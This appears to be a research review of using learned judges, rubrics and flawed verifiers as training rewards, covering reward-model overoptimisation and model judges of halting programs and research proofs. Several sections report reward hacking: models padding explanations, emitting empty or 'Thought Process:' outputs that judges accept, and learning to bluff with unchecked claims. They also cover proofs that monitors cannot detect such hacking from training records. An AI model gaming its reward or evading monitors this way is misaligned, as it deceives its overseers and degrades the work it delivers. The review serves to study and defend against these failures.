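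The scores for conversation are themselves preferences. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to make the comparisons instead of the original language model, the win rates fell to 8.9% for checked mathematics and 21.9% for conversation, though the order stayed the same. Neither figure shows whether the advice in the winning answers was right.

The same difficulty arises in a disagreement about the leading models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that every capability it could measure had followed the same upward curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. It reported that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, was more doubtful in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded on July 2. Ord finds the models useful but thinks they produce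 what users will find convincing. He suggests that as the models get better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to falsify rather than more accurate.

Anthropic has measurements, whereas Ord relies mainly on his experience of using the models. But the measurements don't rule out his explanation, because a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded. A learned judge might also rate more sessions as successful if answers were only becoming harder to fault. The tasks were also easier to check than "open-ended" suggests. In Anthropic's example, Claude had to find why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Nobody had told it where to look, but once it found the faulty setting, it could reproduce the crash and confirm the fix.

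Another of Anthropic's tests used hindsight to label outputs. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what to do next, showing them only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Knowing the outcome makes the judge harder to mislead, but it still has to guess where the model's suggestion would have led. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the figures are more useful for measuring progress between models than for comparing models with people.

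## What happens when a learned judge becomes the training target

A judge's accuracy is an average over the outputs used to test it. Optimising against the judge changes which outputs it scores, and favours the ones it overrates. Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives the top score to any answer with an impressive invented citation. If one answer in 1,000 contains such a citation, the flaw will barely lower the judge's measured accuracy on ordinary answers. But if we generate 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains such a citation, in which case we will keep an answer that does.

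Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually. Whenever an answer with an invented citation gets a high score, training makes such answers more likely, so a rare flaw becomes common. Real reward models have more ordinary weaknesses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes how they learn to favour length and formatting, which correlate with quality in the training data but don't cause it. *Chasing the Tail* traces the problem to the top of the scale, where reward models can't reliably tell excellent responses from great ones. Optimisation moves outputs towards this range.

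### How far one can push a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its preferences between 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

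They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting model, they used the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score relative to the starting model followed two curves:

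best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it erodes. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, the starting model's level, at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Meanwhile, the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

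Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then each extra point of score brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true quality. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is one half when they are equal. Optimisation then improves quality by less than the score suggests, but doesn't reduce it. Quality falls only if the proxy becomes less accurate on the outputs that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

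Larger proxies had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from being optimised against the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. These results come from old models, and the gold model was itself a learned judge, so the experiment measured how far the proxies departed from the gold model. The gold model's own departure from what people want adds further error.

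In a recent update, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. They proved an upper bound on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of labelled comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among responses, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the bound, further optimisation can't raise the bound. More labelled comparisons raise it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the limit they set by about 38%.

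The proof assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw, so a comparison gives no information about other responses. This assumption is too pessimistic, because real reward models generalise from one response to another. But the predicted shape still fitted well when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

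### Language models and rubrics as judges

When the judge is a language model that gives a verdict in words, training can produce outputs that contain no answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and after training 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, which the judge had accepted. A test set of real attempts at problems would not have revealed this flaw in the judge, because real attempts are rarely blank.

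A flaw does this kind of damage only if the model can find it and is reliably rewarded for exploiting it. In a controlled experiment in the same review, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced arithmetic accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. A judge's record on a weak model's answers also doesn't carry over to a stronger model. One judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model wrote them.

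Rubrics, which break quality into separate criteria, fail less dramatically. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, marking each criterion. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak within 600 steps.

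The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue, correctly, that a constant bias would shift this judge's whole curve up or down but wouldn't make it fall as the other curve rises. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a bias that grows as the model's style changes. The outputs also became more uniform and more like templates, which gives them some further evidence.

A better judge would fix only part of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems. Sometimes the training judge credits an answer with meeting a criterion that stronger judges say it fails. In other cases the answer does meet the criteria, but judges without the rubric think it is worse overall.

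### Seven flawed versions of an exact verifier

All of these studies use one judge to check another. Arunkumar and colleagues had a better check, a program that computes the true score of every output. Their task uses rules that allow or block an action on a computer system according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so the program can work out exactly which features were responsible for a decision. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions by naming the responsible features, and its true score was high if it named them and few others.

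Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged the verifier in seven ways and trained the model against each version for 150 steps. The starting model's true score was 0.73. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score after training | Score from that verifier at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.89 |
| Checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 | 1.00, 0.99 |
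| Checks only that no responsible feature is missing | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.35 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| Works from rules with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.46 |
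| Language model reads the explanation | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Training with the second and third verifiers led the model to pad its lists of features. It learned to name eight features when three determined the decision, and a padded list can't fail a test of whether it is long enough. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every output full marks. The training method learns from differences in score between outputs to the same prompt, so it had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

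Random misreading at high rates did as much harm as padding, but the verifier's own score was low in those runs, which would have given a developer reason to worry. In the runs with padding, the score was nearly perfect.

The size of a verifier's scoring errors is a poor predictor of the harm it does. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores that were far off but did no measurable damage, because it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Arunkumar and colleagues propose testing a verifier's rankings before training, on explanations of known quality. The verifier that led the model to pad its explanations preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. The test also measures whether a verifier scores too high or too low on average, because at the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that scored too high did more damage.

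When the padding experiment was repeated in a second software framework, padding did damage in all ten runs, and the damage was clear in seven. But it was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations tested accounts for the difference. The good result for the language-model judge comes from a single run, in which the judge only had to identify which features a text named, a much easier task than judging a proof.

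### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Some methods use no separate judge and reward a model for agreeing with itself. *TTRL* (2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers an unlabelled question many times and the most common answer is treated as correct. Outputs that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents INTUITOR, which instead rewards the model's confidence in its own output.

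The early results were surprisingly good. *TTRL* reports that its method came close to training on the same questions with their true answers. An example with 100 questions shows how training can raise accuracy without any information about which answers are right. On 70 of the questions, the right answer is the most common one and makes up 45% of the model's attempts. On the other 30, a wrong answer is the most common and the right one makes up 20%. A single attempt is right 37.5% of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%. A majority vote would have achieved the same accuracy before training, and the trained model never gives the right answer to the 30 questions it used to get right 20% of the time.

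*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that the odds of the leading answer grow geometrically in a simplified model of this training. If each round doubles those odds, a wrong answer that starts with 40% of the attempts has 57% after one round and about 96% after five. A right answer that started with 35% then has less than 3%. The paper extends this account to confidence and other rewards that come from the model itself. They all strengthen the model's existing preferences. This helps when the model tends to be more confident in correct answers, but otherwise it amplifies errors until the model collapses.

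Sharpening doesn't fully explain the results, though, because *TTRL* also reports accuracy above the original majority vote. The proof assumes that the most common answer to each question never changes. In practice, what a model learns on one question affects its answers to others, so reinforcing a sound method on easy questions, where it produces the majority answer, can correct a wrong majority answer on a harder one. Presumably an unsound method can spread in the same way.

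Later work tries to make the vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards all information about the minority answers, which may include the right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects popular wrong answers by checking them with an outside tool, so it works only where such a verifier exists.

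In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) distinguished two reasons why a majority vote can be wrong. A small sample may by chance favour an answer that isn't the model's most common one, or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. Their method addresses only the first problem, by making smaller updates when the vote could easily have gone the other way. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They note that the second kind of error generally can't be identified without outside supervision, and taking more samples makes the wrong answer win more reliably.

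### What the verdicts cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove a similar limit for training against any fixed, imperfect verifier. They divide outputs into three groups: correct, hacked (wrong but accepted) and rejected. To isolate the effect of false acceptance, they assume the verifier accepts every correct output. Let p be the share of outputs it accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are hacked. Training pushes p up but puts no pressure on q, while the share of all outputs that are correct is p(1 − q). The following figures are invented.

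| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60% | 80% |
| Correct | 54% | 40% |
| Hacked | 6% | 40% |
| Hacked share of accepted outputs | 10% | 50% |

The reward has risen by 20 points and correctness has fallen by 14. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

The right-hand side is the gain in correctness from accepting more outputs, and the left-hand side is the loss as hacked outputs displace correct ones. In the example, the gain averages 14 points and the loss averages 28.

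Whether q grows depends on how the three groups are connected inside the model. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected outputs. Moya and colleagues show that, under idealised training with exact gradients, the hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

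The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because hacked outputs contribute to each update in proportion to their number. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacked outputs over correct ones. In the simplest model, with one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so hacked outputs increase relative to correct ones only if they already outnumber them. A rise from 10%, as in the table, requires outputs that share parameters, as they do in any neural network.

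In small simulations, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted outputs were hacked at the start. At 30% it first rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

A developer would want to notice this during training. Moya and colleagues assume the developer has a record of every prompt, output and verdict, the model's parameters at each step, and anything one can compute from these. Even this record can't show whether there are any hacked outputs. Compare the run in the table with a run in which every accepted output is correct, so that correctness really did rise from 60% to 80%. Both runs start from the same model and make the same random choices, so they produce the same first outputs, which get the same verdicts and lead to the same update, and so on at every later step. The two records are therefore identical, and any alarm that depends on the record will go off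 as often in the harmless case as in the harmful one.

Knowing that some accepted outputs are hacked doesn't show which ones. If the hacked outputs were correct and the correct ones hacked, the verdicts would be the same, and so would the record. Any label a monitor gives an accepted output from that record is therefore right in one case and wrong in the other, so the monitor's chance of error is at least 50% in at least one of them.

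The swap also shows that no method of steering the training that uses only the record can guarantee fewer hacked outputs without also reducing correct ones. With the groups swapped, the run in the table becomes a success, because correct outputs rise from 6% to 40% and hacked ones fall from 54% to 40%. A correction based only on the record that would have prevented the harm in the original run would also have prevented this improvement.

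### What the proofs leave open

These results are about guarantees, and they allow any pattern of correctness that fits the verdicts. Most such patterns are absurd. In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, the model replaces digits according to a rule, and the verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Swapping the groups there would mean that answers following the rule are wrong and some answers breaking it are right, which anyone who has read the question can dismiss. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude the patterns their proofs rely on, and that a monitor may well succeed on a particular task.

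The proofs also keep the starting model fixed while they vary which outputs are correct. This is artificial for a pretrained language model, because its parameters come from text about the world. They are part of the record and are already evidence about which outputs are correct. Two cases can produce identical records without being equally likely. Someone with good reason to think the model's internal states track truth on this kind of question could use those states to decide between the cases. The proofs show only that the verdicts can't provide that reason.

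Some evidence suggests that such information survives when a model's outputs become unreliable. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded models for a claim that nobody checked. In their programming task, a model could call a program correct and receive a fixed reward, or call it buggy and receive a reward only if it supplied an input on which the program failed. When the rewards were set wrongly, models learned to bluff. In an equivalent task with logic problems, a simple probe fitted to the model's activations before this training could still detect the truth after the model's honesty had fallen sharply.

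This is encouraging, but an exact checker was available for that problem, and in other experiments probes often detected something other than truth. If a probe's output became part of the reward, training could also exploit the probe, as it can any other learned judge.

### Slowing the decline

The simplest defence is to optimise less. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier. Moya and colleagues show that keeping the divergence small does limit hacking. If the divergence is K, the share of hacked outputs differs from its starting value by at most √(K/2), so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. But the penalty limits improvements in the same way, and once the model is better than the starting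 model, the penalty pulls it back towards its old errors.

As a defence, Yang and colleagues drop a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Over the last 200 steps, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 7 points on science questions and up to 3 on medical ones. The decline slowed but did not stop, and with half of the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. Stopping at the peak would have given a much higher score, since the ordinary run had reached 67.5% by then and the best average late in training with criteria dropped was 57.4%. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much to run.

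Fresh labels address the cause more directly because they train the reward model on outputs the optimised model now produces. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. At the distance d where the gold score peaks in a single round, the gain without fresh labels is βd, so four rounds would multiply it by about 2.4. They calculated this from their curves rather than measuring it, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Fresh labels also don't correct the labellers' own errors.

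Another option is to combine several reward models and trust the more pessimistic ones. When researchers tried this in a version of Gao and colleagues' design, it reduced overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. Moya and colleagues cite a study in which such ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, as one would expect if the models share some errors. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison in which nine leading language-model judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

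When part of a task can be checked, it helps to reward that part more. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, no run ended in bluffing if the expected reward for an honest attempt exceeded the reward for the unchecked claim. One of their models found a working counterexample 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked claim. But when the expected reward for an honest attempt was three times the reward for the unchecked claim, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

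### Audits during training

To reduce hacking, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted outputs. They use the audited outputs to estimate the direction of parameter change that would most increase hacking, then subtract a multiple of it from each update. If they audit only a quarter of the accepted outputs, they count each hacked output they find four times so that the estimate is right on average.

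If this direction overlaps with the one that increases acceptance, subtracting it would suppress correct outputs along with hacked ones, so the method first removes the overlap. To a first approximation, the correction then leaves total acceptance unchanged, and any drop in hacked outputs comes with an equal rise in correct ones. The paper proves that the hacked share falls as long as the correction outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward. The full theorem requires audits that cover every hacked output, but partial coverage can work if the audited outputs give roughly the right direction.

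They tested the method on the digit task using Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each prompt contained a misleading hint with the correct last two digits but at least one wrong digit elsewhere, so a model could satisfy the verifier by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
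| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier's reward alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, auditing all accepted outputs | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Correction, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without removing the overlap, auditing all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without removing the overlap, auditing a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Someone who saw only the acceptance rates would think all five training runs had gone equally well. The overlap, the most elaborate part of the method, improved correctness early on but made no difference to the final result. When Moya and colleagues audited everything, correctness after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with the overlap and 65.6% without it.

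Auditing every accepted output amounts to having a verifier, so the runs that audited only a quarter are more interesting. With the overlap removed, they needed only 72 audits on average. But this was an easy case because the model had already learned the correct procedure and the audits were never wrong. Nearly all of the hacking also presumably consisted of copying the hint, so each audit helped the model recognize other instances. Flawed proofs go wrong in many different ways, and finding a missing case in one may not help much in detecting a false lemma in another. If the expert auditor misses the same subtle gaps as the judge, the correction will treat those proofs as correct.

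## Evidence from problems that have no general check

Anyone can compute the right answer in Moya and colleagues' digit task. No procedure can determine in every case whether a program stops, a prose proof is sound or a scientific theory is right, so tests on these questions come closer to showing whether a model can judge without a verifier. But researchers still grade the models on cases that people have settled.

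### Whether a program will stop

Sultan and colleagues took their C programs and the expected verdicts from a 2025 competition for software analysis tools. About two-thirds of the programs stop on every input, and the rest run forever on some inputs. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on the programs that stop and 0.97 on the others, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.73 and 0.49. A judge that said every program stops would score 0.79 and 0.

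In the competition, correctly saying that a program stops earns 2 points, wrongly saying so loses 32, and answering "unknown" scores zero. Saying that a program stops therefore raises a judge's expected score only if the judge is at least 94% sure. Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers from GPT-5 and counted a verdict only if all ten agreed. Scored this way, GPT-5 would have come second, behind the specialised tool PROTON.

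The models were much worse at backing up their verdicts. A model that said a program could run forever also had to provide a *witness*, a graph of a path through the program that loops back on itself. A separate tool then checked whether the program could follow that path. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts of this kind came with a valid witness. None of GPT-5's graphs had formatting errors, so formatting does not explain the low rate.

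Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler witness on 40 short programs. The model had to state which inputs make the program run forever, for example "x is negative and y is zero", and a logic solver compared its answer with a condition that human annotators had worked out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 87% of attempts. It also succeeded on 80% with the graph format, twice its rate on the full set, so program length and complexity probably matter more than the format. On 40 programs whose conditions involve products and squares, it stated the right inputs 77% of the time.

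These results are consistent with Turing's theorem, which rules out a procedure that can correctly decide, for *every* program, whether it halts. For any finite list of programs, some procedure is right about all of them, because it could simply store the answers. A model that always gives its most probable verdict, and may not answer "unknown", must be wrong about some program. Following Turing's argument, one can write a program that runs the model on its own code and then does the opposite of what the model predicts, but programs like this don't appear in software competitions.

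One can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann Hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether this program would ever stop. A model would probably have answered that it runs forever, because most mathematicians believed the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof, which serves as the witness here, has since shown that this answer is right, but before the proof existed the model would have been repeating a common opinion.

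The competition has no programs whose correct answer is unknown, so the F1 scores are little evidence of how models would do on them. Even on the competition's programs, scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the high scores, since renaming the functions and variables made no difference.

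### Research proofs and their referees

The usual source of answers for research-level proofs is First Proof, whose problems OpenAI tried. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research and kept their answers encrypted for a short time. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on a second set of ten and recruited about 30 mathematicians to referee the 39 solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed.

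The referees noticed that the AI solutions tended to work out routine parts meticulously and skip over the hardest steps. Some solutions gave "standard arguments" as the justification for a key claim, and others cited papers that don't contain the result. These errors arose in real attempts at proofs, unlike inserted errors, which *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns can be unnatural.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested four judges on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, of which mathematicians had found 10 invalid and 11 valid. Sun's own judge tries to write out every step in more detail, noting which facts come from the proof and which from outside, and it requires a proof or a precise source for each outside fact. When it finds a flaw, it checks again to avoid false alarms. A proof passes only if every step does. The table gives averages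 over three runs, and a rejection counted as correct only if the judge also pointed to a faulty step.

| Judge | Valid proofs passed, of 11 | Invalid proofs caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's step-by-step judge | 8 | 10 |

The ordinary judges caught most of the ten invalid proofs. Sun's judge caught all ten, but it and the method of reading one sentence at a time each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that a judge rarely accepts them, since one that accepts 26% of invalid proofs would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten.

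The valid proofs that Sun's judge rejected relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are positive even though the formal definition allows them to be zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws, but Sun suspects that it had learned from public discussion of these problems.

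Results on a larger collection are less favourable. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real and serious. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports its results on 59 invalid and 35 valid First Proof solutions, and on two sets of solutions to contest problems. The underlying model, gpt-oss-120b, was deliberately weak, to imitate problems that a judge cannot reliably assess. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method rejected when allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

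| Method | Putnam contest | *Hard2Verify* | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 readings | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, second agent trained on labelled errors | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means that only a judge that accepts everything would have stayed within the limit. Even the best method accepts nearly 38% of the invalid research proofs. If it accepts 95% of the valid ones and half of all the proofs it sees are valid, about 72% of those it accepts will be valid. If only one proof in ten is valid, that falls to 22%. These figures are rough because, with 35 valid proofs, the 5% limit allows only one wrongful rejection.

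Stronger models still miss many errors. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, asked GPT-5.5 to find the errors that referees had found in 16 solutions from the second batch. It found 54% when it read the proofs directly, and 66% when it first rewrote each proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked the modules separately. In both cases, about three-quarters of the errors it reported were real.

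There were only 24 errors, so the gap between the two methods is about three errors. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and judged which of its own findings matched, so the grading relied partly on a learned model. Additional direct readings of the same proofs found almost no new errors, which suggests that GPT-5.5 was missing the same ones each time.

The 16 solutions were also easier to classify than most. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system, whose proofs each had many errors, and then left out nearly half of the remaining solutions because the referees gave them mixed or intermediate ratings. A yes-or-no label would have been least reliable for those solutions.

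Another source of labels is a set of 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. These papers are close to what a judge would face in practice, since the authors presumably believed their proofs when they posted them. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight attempts at each paper. *SnapJudge* (2026) took its labels from reviewers of withdrawn conference papers. In 81% of pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the proof that reviewers had called flawed below the one they had called correct, but there were only 30 proofs.

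Some errors are hard to catch because the wording shows no sign of them. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for First Proof questions. All eight rested on an important claim that the model had not justified. Their detector searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "fundamental result" and had another model judge whether the claim needed support. It caught four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrase. One of these applied a real theorem to a case that its conditions don't cover, which a judge can notice only by comparing the conditions with the case.

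First Proof has since adopted scoring that can favor systems able to judge their own work. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof in the third batch, released in October 2026, could score below zero, while a blank page or a partial result identified as such scored zero for correctness.

### Contest proofs

Models grade proofs from mathematics contests much better. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that earlier studies found very high agreement between model judges and people, though with systematic biases. Barkallah and colleagues' smaller model found around 90% of the faulty steps in *Hard2Verify*.

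*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 300 olympiad-level solutions that people had graded. When the model read each solution once, it passed 92% of the valid ones and caught about 68% of the invalid ones. When it checked the whole solution, each half and each quarter, and rejected the solution as soon as any check found an error, it passed 86% of the valid ones and caught 84% of the invalid ones.

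Some of the rejections counted as wrong were correct. Huang and colleagues reread solutions that the annotators had marked valid but a judge had rejected. In 8 of 10 cases, Gemini 3 Pro had found a critical error that the annotators had missed. GPT-5 had done so in 9 of 20 and found minor slips in another 9. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, had found a critical error in only 1 of 20, and 18 of its objections were nonsense.

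Some of the strongest judges' apparent mistakes are therefore mistakes in the labels. But Huang and colleagues reread only the proofs that a judge had marked more strictly than the annotators. If a judge and the annotators missed the same error, the judge was still counted as correct, so the corrected figures could overstate the judges' accuracy.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although people often treat the experts' agreement rate as the upper limit. Suppose two referees are each right about 90% of proofs and make independent errors. They agree with each other on 82% of proofs, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. However, a judge scored against an expert's labels gets no credit for being more accurate than that expert unless someone rechecks the disagreements. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes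 such a check. Two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The judge was wrong about the other three because it had compared the proofs with a human proof that covered an extra case the statement didn't require.

Contest problems have fairly short solutions that use standard methods, so a strong model can often solve the problem itself and compare its solution with the proof. Research proofs depend on specialised literature and unstated conventions, which makes this harder.

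### Grading judges after the fact

In all of these tests, somebody knew the answers before the judge saw the proofs. OpenAI's October 2026 release makes another kind of test possible. The company published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, with Lean versions of many of the proofs and more to come, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) found Lean versions for about 42% of the main results. Models could judge the remaining manuscripts now, and researchers could compare those verdicts with new Lean versions as they appear. No published study seems to have done this yet.

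The main difficulty is that successful formalisation supplies only positive examples, so a judge that approved every manuscript would agree with Lean every time. A failed attempt to formalise a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label steps in prose proofs and includes a blind audit of steps that failed. Most steps that failed because of formalisation problems were sound, as were 13 of the 30 steps whose failure the method had attributed to a mathematical mistake.

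Readers' corrections provide some negative examples. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The resulting figure of 17 out of 722 isn't an error rate because, as Liu notes, about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

Lean can also confirm a theorem whose prose proof has a gap. OSVerify, running on a stronger model, reviewed eleven of OpenAI's preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. If Lean versions now confirm those conclusions, grading OSVerify against Lean would count its eleven correct findings as errors. A fair test would have to compare the formal and prose proofs step by step.

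*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that a proof-writing agent with OSVerify as its judge resolved three open conjectures, and that experts later confirmed the proofs. This is encouraging, and it is the closest anyone has come to checking a judge's accepted outputs afterwards. To estimate the judge's precision, though, we would also need to know how many proofs it accepted that turned out to be wrong. Liu also describes a case in which twelve rounds of checks by leading models found no errors in a draft number theory proof, and OSVerify then found one. But Liu presents OSVerify as one of his group's own systems, and these cases don't show how often it raises false alarms with strong models.

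As with Alpöge's proof, someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the prose one. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) cites an OpenAI manuscript that requires an object to be two-dimensional, a condition that the Lean version leaves out. Such an omission can make a theorem stronger if the condition was an assumption, because the theorem then covers more cases, or weaker if it was part of the conclusion, because the theorem then proves less about the object. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in a preprint, discussed in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, that parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof don't match their Lean versions.

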